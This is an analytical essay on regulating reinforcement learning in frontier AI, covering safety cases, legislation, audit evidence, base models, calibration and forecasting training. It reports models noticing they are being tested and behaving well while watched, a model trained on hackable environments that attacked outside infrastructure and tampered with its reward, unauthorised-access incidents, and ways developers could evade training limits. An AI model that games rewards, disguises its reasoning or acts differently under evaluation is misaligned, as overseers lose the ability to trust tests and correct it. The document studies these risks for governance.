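OpenAI made its most general proposal on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about developing a model, including training and fine-tuning it.

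The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Developers should have people and AI agents check the training tasks, and set graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The rate at which o3 remarked on being tested rose to 20.6% of attempts at alignment tests, so a blocking level of 10% would have stopped training partway through, and one of 25% would have let it finish.

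By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage. It still calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also decides on its own safeguards: an internal group recommends them and leadership can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee.

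Predictor plans require that no reward depend on the effects of an output, and a safety case could include that claim. OpenAI's guidelines set a weaker standard, since they are meant to stop training from rewarding cheating but still allow rewards for legitimate results.

### What laws and bills regulate

No law enacted in 2025 or 2026 appears to restrict reinforcement learning as a method. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on two laws, California's frontier AI act of 2025 and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. A pure predictor and a heavily reinforced agent trained with the same compute would fall on the same side of each threshold.

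The proposals of late 2026 are mostly about capability and speed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, but describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". One principle would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Another would allow the government to block training when a model's capabilities pass a threshold and its safeguards have not kept up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, and that it moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. The move delays pretraining, the stage of training that proponents of the predictor plans trust most.

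Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This bill would also apply to AI systems based on their capability.

OpenAI's answer to Amodei could end up restricting pretraining, which is the wrong stage. OpenAI proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would be based on perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity.

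Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without lowering its perplexity. R1-Zero's competition score rose to five times that of its base model, whose perplexity was fixed before the run began. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Unless the other evaluations compensated for these weaknesses, the thresholds would restrict better predictors but not training on outcome rewards.

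### The proposal to bar long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argued that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They meant systems that produce plans and prefer the ones they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. They also wanted strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

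Their reason for a ban was that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, since a capable enough agent could behave well while people were watching. This conflicts with the approach OpenAI has since taken. A safety case relies on evidence from tests and monitoring, and if a capable planner can manipulate that evidence, the case is weakest for the systems that most need one. Apollo did not take much comfort from Astra's good behaviour because the model so often remarked on being tested, which is a mild version of the same problem.

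The definition is harder to apply to language models than to older kinds of agent. An inspector can find a chess program's search procedure in its code. Astra has no separate planning component, and researchers can't yet tell from its parameters whether it selects plans for their long-term results. A regulator would have to infer this from how developers trained the model or from its behaviour, which the proposal gives reasons to distrust as evidence.

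The capability threshold would also be hard to enforce. Suppose a law barred agents that can complete tasks that take a person 24 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, so the best-known measurement would not show whether the model was legal. A threshold on resources would be easier to check, but lawmakers would have to lower it as training became more efficient.

Another objection is that if agents outperform tools, as Gwern argues, a country that bars agents gives up an advantage to any country that doesn't. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This objection is serious against a ban in one country, but weaker against an international ban that each side could verify.

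### Writing a limit on training

A regulator could avoid judging whether a model is an agent by limiting the training that tends to produce one. The obvious versions of such a rule each leave a way to comply on paper:

| Rule | What an auditor would inspect | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning may use only a set share of training compute | Compute logs, with the purpose of every job | Train on the outputs of another model that had more |
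| Attempts may last only a set number of steps | Episode lengths, and the code that assigns credit | Cut a long task into short attempts and score each by its expected effect on the final result |
| Rewards may not depend on outcomes | Reward code, and the training data of any model used as a grader | Use a grader that learned from outcomes earlier |
| Training may use only approved environments | The environment list, with a fingerprint of each version | Change an outside service that an approved environment relies on |

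Under a limit of ten steps per episode, a developer can still train a model on a 100-step task. The developer splits the task into ten attempts, each starting where the last one stopped, and trains a second model to estimate the chance of final success from any point. The reward for each attempt is the change in that estimate. If tampering at step 5 raises the estimate from 30% to 90%, the first attempt earns 0.6 for it, although the benefit comes at step 100. Every logged episode is ten steps long, so an auditor would find the problem only by asking how the developer trained the second model. MONA has the same weakness when its approval is based on observed success.

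Even the words "reinforcement learning" are a poor basis for a rule. A developer can generate many attempts, keep the successful ones and fine-tune the model on them, and call this supervised training. If successes earn 1 and failures earn 0, and the attempts come from the current model, the average update is proportional to

Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y)

This is also the basic reinforcement-learning update, before subtracting the group's mean. Repeating the cycle is therefore a form of outcome training. A sound definition would cover any training that selects a model's outputs by their results, whatever the algorithm is called.

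Such a definition would also cover ordinary quality control, such as filtering a set of model-written examples to remove code that doesn't run. The rule would need an exception for this, which a developer could then try to apply too broadly.

### What an auditor would find

Anthropic's review of its own environments gives an idea of the work involved. In spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and required every repaired environment to be certified again. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. To detect that, an auditor would have to trace what each grader received as input, because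 a list of environments would not show it.

Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use. To see how much such faults matter, it trained a model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. The model had not misbehaved to that degree before this training. This is good evidence that the choice of training environments affects how a model behaves, but it doesn't show how many faulty environments a normal mix can include before the model's behavior gets worse.

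Records of what models did are as important as code. In its assessment of its models' unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic (2026) reports that it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing records for an outside body, which is a strong argument for audits. The missed transcripts also show why auditors should not let the developer choose the sample.

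Companies are giving outsiders more access, but the companies set the terms. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess, among other claims, whether training did not incentivise subversion. For this it will get selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training, which is most of what an auditor would need to check a limit on rewards.

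OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Assessors also need the right to return and check fixes. In October METR and Redwood Research described vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

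### Distillation around a limit

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, is the hardest evasion to prevent. If a law capped reinforcement learning at 1% of a model's pretraining compute, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning would both comply, on Epoch AI's estimates, because they learned from other reasoning models. A company could train a private model with as much reinforcement learning as it liked, train a second model on the first one's solutions, and sell only the second.

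The regulator could count the teacher's reinforcement learning against the student's limit. If both models belong to one company, an auditor could find the transfer in the logs, since a million solutions of 5,000 tokens each would require the teacher to generate five billion tokens. Finding the transfer is much harder if the developer ran an open model as the teacher on rented machines, or bought the text from a broker. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, but as part of protecting America's lead over China. Measures against foreign copying would not stop an American company from distilling its own unrestricted teacher.

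A regulator also cannot trace all the text that reinforcement-learned models contribute to training data. Public web pages now contain some of it, so even a new base model trained on those pages absorbs some. A workable rule would probably have to exempt this incidental exposure and require developers to declare any model whose outputs they deliberately collected for training. It could also allow training on a declared model's outputs if the developer filters them and opens the filter to inspection, though the limit's effectiveness would then depend on the filter.

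## Keeping models without reinforcement learning for sensitive uses

A company or government agency could keep some of its own models free of reinforcement learning, even though it can't control how other developers train theirs. It would use these base or lightly tuned models for forecasting, research and high-stakes advice, where a model that chooses answers for their results could do the most harm, and use agents for other work. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* went further and asked developers to stay with pure language modelling altogether. Base models do some of this work better than versions given further training, but they are much worse at hard problems. A recent base model is also less purely a predictor of human writing than its name suggests.

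### Calibration and forecasting

Pretraining encourages good calibration, meaning that events a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The classic evidence that later training damages calibration is OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

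Newer measurements show the same pattern. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families with their post-trained versions on trivia questions. The post-trained version was worse calibrated in all three families. Olmo 2's developers released a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, and every method they used made calibration worse.

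The team then had each base model score the answers that its post-trained version had written. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a group of answers with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy counts as 20 points off. The post-trained Llama model's confidence in its answers was off by 17 points, while the base model's confidence in the same answers was off by 3. The gaps were 34 and 11 points for Qwen, and 21 and 3 for Olmo.

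This suggests a modest use for a base model, as a second opinion on how far to trust a more capable one. But on a harder set of questions, the base models' confidence was still off by 23 to 32 points. Rescaling the post-trained model's probabilities by a single number, fitted to answers that people have marked right or wrong, is simpler and did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons that Tan and colleagues report. For questions about the future, though, those labels take a long time to arrive. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that needs no labels, which is to ask the trained model the same question repeatedly and measure how often it gives the same answer. Across five Qwen3 models, this was a better guide than the base model's confidence.

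Base models also lose their calibration when they reason before answering. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including some with under a billion parameters, but were underconfident when they reasoned first. This is a problem for forecasting, because the hard questions need reasoning.

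Because a base model's training text all comes from the past, it may continue a news report dated 2030 as someone writing fiction today would, instead of forecasting what will happen. Hubinger and colleagues saw hints of this in a GPT-3.5 model, which often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. They suggest training on documents in order of date, or labelling each document with its date and web address so that a prompt can specify a reliable source and a future date.

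### Variety and the simulation of people

A base model's answers vary much more than those of its instruction-tuned version. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from both versions of Qwen3-14B and grouped them by similar wording. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups per question on average, and the tuned model's into 3.6. For 28.5% of questions, all ten of the tuned model's answers fell into one group, compared with 1% for the base model. Because the method compares wording, it may count two phrasings of the same answer as different.

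West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested variety in a hiding game, where it has a practical benefit. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. A player who hides at random would win about 85% of rounds. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters won 75.5%, Meta's own tuned version 31%, and a version whose training included reinforcement learning 33.2%. A company that wanted unpredictable inspections could use a random number generator instead of a base model. It would be harder to find a simple program to replace the models at writing poetry, where human judges found the base models' poems more original and the tuned models' more pleasant.

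Someone planning a policy might want a model to predict how a population would respond to it. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of prediction with 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A score of 100 means the model predicts exactly how people's answers divide, and 0 means it does no better than assuming an even split. If people divide 70 to 30 and the model predicts 60 to 40, its error is half that of an even split, so it scores about 50.

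Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the base models did better. Hu and colleagues explain this with the two directions of the KL divergence. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people write, so the model covers the whole range of opinion. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lets a model drop most of that range and concentrate on answers that earn high reward.

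This is a fairly narrow win. The best base model scored 15.9 overall, while DeepSeek-R1, which was heavily trained with reinforcement learning, scored 34.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored 40.8. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to write out percentages.

Current models still understate how much people differ. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), the general-purpose models near the top of the rankings reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread in human responses. Centaur-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments, reproduced 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third and fourth at predicting individuals but ninth and eleventh at predicting the distribution of a group's answers.

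Centaur is a reason to consider lightly tuned models as well as base models. Similar evidence supports ordinary supervised tuning, which trains a model to predict example answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that, in a series of models built on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised tuning stayed better calibrated than one with preference optimisation added. In West and Potts's games, the supervised version usually came second to the base model. Supervised tuning still did some harm in the Olmo 2 results, but it could make a model usable with less loss of calibration and variety than the full recipe.

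### The capability gap

A base model needs some help to be usable because it continues a document and doesn't reliably do what the user asks. A patient who describes chest pain might get a useful answer, another patient's story or an advertisement, since all of these follow such descriptions on the web. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned version on open-ended requests, but the tuned version's answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality. A reward model gave the quality scores, and it probably favours a model that developers tuned to score well with such graders, but that bias probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

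The gap is also wide on problems with checkable answers, as R1-Zero's gains in competition mathematics showed. In a much smaller experiment, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on mathematics problems with DeepSeek's method. The trained version solved 74% of a standard set of competition problems, while the base model solved 49.8%. On graduate-level science questions, which were not part of the training, the trained version scored 35.4% and the base model 27.8%.

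These problems are all short. Long tasks should be harder still for a base model, which has had no training in recovering from its own mistakes. An adviser that reads a case file, looks up the law and drafts an opinion over several hours needs this skill.

### Sampling instead of training

As Yue and colleagues' results suggested, the base model already has some of the missing performance, and a user can recover it by using more compute on each question. The simplest method is to generate many answers and keep one that passes a check. If a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 200 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 98% of the time.

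The check has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Of the 200 attempts, about four right answers and two wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right two times in three. If the base model succeeds in only 0.2% of attempts, an accepted answer is right about one time in six. Tests for code and formal proofs can be accurate enough. No such check exists for a forecast about next year or for advice on whether to have an operation, so this method helps least with the uses people would reserve a base model for.

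Choosing an answer by its result is also a kind of optimisation. If an official asks for 200 briefings and picks the most convincing, the winner will be convincing, whether or not it is correct. As with quantilization, the effect is limited, because picking from 200 attempts makes any answer at most 200 times as likely. An exploit that the base model produces once in a million attempts would therefore get through at most once in 5,000 questions. The selection also doesn't change the weights, so it leaves no trained disposition unless someone later trains a model on the winning answers.

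Karan and Du's method needs no checker. It makes the base model's likely answers even likelier by raising the probability of each complete answer y to a power α and rescaling:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

Suppose a model has three possible solutions to a problem. Solution X starts by factorising and has a probability of 40%. Solutions Y and Z both start with a substitution and have probabilities of 30% each. Raising each probability to the power α = 4 gives 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, which add up to 0.0418. Dividing by this total raises X's probability to 61%.

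Lowering a model's temperature, the usual way to make its output more predictable, gives a very different result because it applies the same power to each token instead of to the whole answer. At the first step, the model has a 40% chance of factorising and a 60% chance of substituting. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives substitution 84% of the total, which Y and Z then share.

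| Solution | Base model | Whole answer sharpened, α = 4 | Each token sharpened, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Y | 30% | 19% | 42% |
| Z | 30% | 19% | 42% |

Computing the sum over every possible answer is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate the result with a standard statistical technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program drafts part of an answer, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It always keeps a rewrite that is more likely than the original and sometimes keeps one that is less likely. In the simplest version, with α = 4, it has a one-in-eight chance of keeping a rewrite that is half as likely as the original. The program repeats this ten times, then extends the draft by 192 tokens and starts again.

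For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Whole answers sharpened | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Short programs | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

Sharpening closed 87% of the gap in mathematics, and lowering the temperature alone closed 67%. Sharpening also did better than reinforcement learning at programming, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. When Karan and Du drew many answers to each question, the sharpened model kept finding new solutions while the reinforced model levelled off.

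Their most dramatic result is less convincing. On Phi-3.5-mini, sharpening beat reinforcement learning at programming by almost 60 percentage points, but that model was already instruction-tuned, and reinforcement learning had lowered its score. All three models were small and received very little reinforcement learning by current standards, so we can't assume the 87% holds for a frontier model.

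Sharpening is also limited by the compute it needs. It used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary answering when answers averaged 679 tokens. The multiple grows in proportion to length, so at 10,000 tokens it would be about 130. Follow-up methods, such as those in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) and a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), use less compute by rewriting mainly where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. *Sample Where You Struggle* also describes a variant that adds an outside reward, which again requires a reliable checker.

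Sharpening loses some of the base model's advantages. In the example, X's 61% is no longer an estimate of anything, and a forecaster would have to use the original 40%. If X is wrong, sharpening makes the error more common. The method also favours some openings because they lead to likely endings, whereas Hubinger and colleagues assume a predictor that makes each output the best prediction and never picks early outputs to make later ones easier. But sharpening selects only for probable text, regardless of its effect on a reader, so it departs much less from prediction than training on outcomes does.

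### AI text in the training data

A base model learns to predict its training text, and more and more of that text comes from other AIs. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million web pages and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages open to web crawlers contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, and it was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Developers filter the pages they collect, so the share in a training set could be quite different.

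Some developers also add AI text on purpose. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked how often the open model Olmo 3 wrote "wait", a word typical of reasoning models, at different stages of its training. During ordinary pretraining, the model wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After a later phase that included written-out reasoning from AI models, the rate was 4.03. The model at that stage still counts as a base model because no one had yet trained it with reinforcement learning, but it had learned to predict the output of models that other developers had trained that way.

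Older base models seem much less affected. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found no instance of the phrase "as an AI language model" in the Pile, a pretraining dataset of 383 billion tokens, and very few in a newer one, though the phrase was common in post-training data. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the internal pattern that marks the assistant character in tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and strengthened it in the base versions. The base models mostly responded in the voice of helpful people, and the association with being an AI came later, in post-training.

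For now, the most likely AI author is an ordinary chatbot, and the harm is that a base model picks up a chatbot's habits, such as flattery. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which a model predicts what a hostile superintelligence would write. No such system needs to exist or appear in the training data, because the model only has to assign some probability to one being the author. The predictor needn't be very capable to be dangerous, either. A human researcher doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence's writing would be a dangerous adviser, even with only human ability.

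Drawing many samples makes this worse. If each sample has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a hostile AI, the chance that at least one of 200 does so is 18%, and a checker that looks for exceptional work may well choose that one. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because if the model is already certain whether such AIs exist, all its samples reflect the same belief and drawing more adds little risk. Hubinger and colleagues also advise against feeding a model's output back to it to extend its research, because a year's worth of results appearing overnight is evidence that an AI wrote them. This counts against the chains of model calls that Brandes considered safe, which are the obvious way to do long tasks with a base model.

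They suggest removing AI text from the data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. But even a little leftover AI text would contradict that rule, and detectors miss a lot. One of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used caught only 15% of AI text in a test on languages other than English. Even removing all of it might not be enough, since a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

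Another suggestion is to train only on text from before AI writing was common. Several teams have built models like this, though for history and finance rather than safety. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes others, including ChronoGPT, a series of models with a training cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT's developers wanted to test forecasts with models whose training text ended before the outcome.

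Training on less data makes a model weaker. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on about 270 times as much text as the 1913 model. *Chronologic* (2026) tested Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on nineteenth- and twentieth-century text. Talkie-1930 was the best model at assigning high probability to authentic period writing, but it scored 20.3 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

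A safety-minded developer could end the training data at 2021 instead of 1913 and keep far more text. The model would then know nothing about the last five years, which matters for most forecasts. The user could put recent news in the prompt, but much of that news is about powerful AI, so it would bring back the very possibility the cutoff was meant to rule out.

A predictor can still portray a harmful person. A base model that can imitate a swindler to help a fraud investigator can also do it to help a swindler, and it hasn't been trained to refuse. An institution would have to control who writes the prompts and check the model's output.

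### What still counts as a base model

Researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning within pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, the model writes reasoning before it predicts the next token and earns a reward if the prediction is right. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does something similar with the next passage of text. In *RLP* (2025), the reward is how much the reasoning increases the log-probability of the true next token. If reasoning raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. RLP raised the average score of a small Qwen3 base model on mathematics and science tests by 19%.

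These rewards still compare the model's output with existing text, which preserves one of pretraining's most important safety properties. But they reward the model's reasoning for the prediction it leads to, so the reasoning no longer has to resemble human reasoning. Someone choosing a model for sensitive work can't tell from the label "base model" which phases of training used rewards, what those rewards measured or whether the data included other models' reasoning, and would need to find out.

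Developers of open models still publish base models, including base versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents another in unusual detail, along with versions that apply reinforcement learning directly to it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family, which makes that family one of the best for measuring what each stage of training changes.

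No institution appears to have reserved base models for forecasting, research or advice as a safety measure. An institution that wanted to do this today could choose an older model such as Llama 3.1, which predates most AI text on the web but is far behind current systems. It could choose a newer model such as Olmo 3 and accept that it has already learned from AI reasoning. It could also pay to pretrain its own model on text it had vetted, but it would then have to persuade its staff to use a model that solves fewer problems than the agents they use for their other work.

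## Reinforcement learning on forecasting accuracy

Hard forecasts require reasoning, but base models tend to lose their calibration when they reason. Another option is to keep reinforcement learning but reward only accurate forecasts. The model reasons in writing and then states a probability. Its reward depends on how close that probability is to the actual outcome, so pleasing a reader does not increase its reward. Whether the model remains a predictor depends largely on whether its forecasts can influence the events they describe.

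### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability q. The expected score for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

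Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting its true belief. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. The pretraining loss is also one, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

The other term, q(1 − q), is the loss that remains even with perfect honesty. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0099 for an event that is 99% certain. A forecaster can reduce it only by influencing events to make them more predictable.

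### Training on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose outcomes were already known. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and collected news headlines from before that date. The 14-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on R1's outputs, read the question and headlines, reasoned, and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, or −1 if it gave no readable probability.

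Training used each question only once and moved on to later questions after each update. On a second pass, the model would have learned the outcomes instead of how to forecast them.

DeepSeek's update rule needed a change, because dividing by the group's standard deviation encourages overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. Under the Brier score, the forecast of 1 does better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't. On average it does worse by 0.01, so the score favours 0.9. But with only two forecasts in the group, dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The forecast of 1 then gets +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so training favours it.

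Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With the standard method, 39.3% of forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. One forecast gave a 0% chance that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance with Macron. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. The team added penalties for this and a possible bonus for a good explanation, so the reward in those runs no longer depended only on accuracy.

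Their best model used another algorithm that avoids the division, and trained on a further 100,000 machine-generated questions. They combined seven of its forecasts for each of 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

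The training clearly helped, and it took a fairly small model slightly past o1. The market was still well ahead of both.

A single outcome is also a noisy training signal, because a well-calibrated forecast of 80% looks wrong one time in five. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reduces the noise by using the market price as the correct answer. With only 512 questions, its small models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a model trained this way learns to predict what traders believe, including their mistakes. If traders read its forecasts, it could also move the price that determines its reward.

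### Answers with a confidence attached

Many questions have more than two possible answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give one answer and a probability q that it was right. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If an answer has a chance s of being correct and the model reports that chance honestly, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s), or s². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it.

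Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic score, the model can do better by being wrong on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training with a reward for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was off by an average of 37 percentage points. With the combined reward, the error was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 40 points for the base model, 46 after training on correctness and 21 after training on the combined reward. At least in this small model, the usual damage to calibration came from what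 the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied this to world events. Language models used about 248,000 news articles to generate some 745,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Filtering reduced these to about 52,000.

When Chandak and colleagues used Damani and colleagues' reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This is because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues then added another 1 for a correct answer, which raised the guess's average to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The addition doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the most on average by reporting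 its confidence honestly.

On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model. It also became better calibrated on general science and knowledge tests, and its probabilities for events as far ahead as 2028 became more consistent with one another.

These results are encouraging for accuracy, but both forecasting teams began with models that other developers had already trained to reason. Rewarding calibration may not remove habits learned in that earlier training, such as looking for weaknesses in a grader. Damani and colleagues show that the method can also start from a base model, which would suit a predictor plan better.

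### Leaked answers

A resolved question teaches a model to forecast only if the model can't find the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues initially selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. A model corrected most of the faulty questions, and a text search identified the rest.

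Other leaks are harder to filter out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes searches that return revealing results despite a date limit. One search on a topic connected with 6 January 2021 returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of what happened that day. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a company shut down in 2024, news articles from 2025 will rarely mention it, so a program that writes questions from those articles will rarely ask about its results. A question about a company's results therefore suggests that the company survived.

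The model may also have learned about the event in pretraining. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore its knowledge of later events doesn't work, because the model can't reliably identify when it learned something. Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions dated after all the training questions had resolved, and used o3 to look for news that should not yet have been available.

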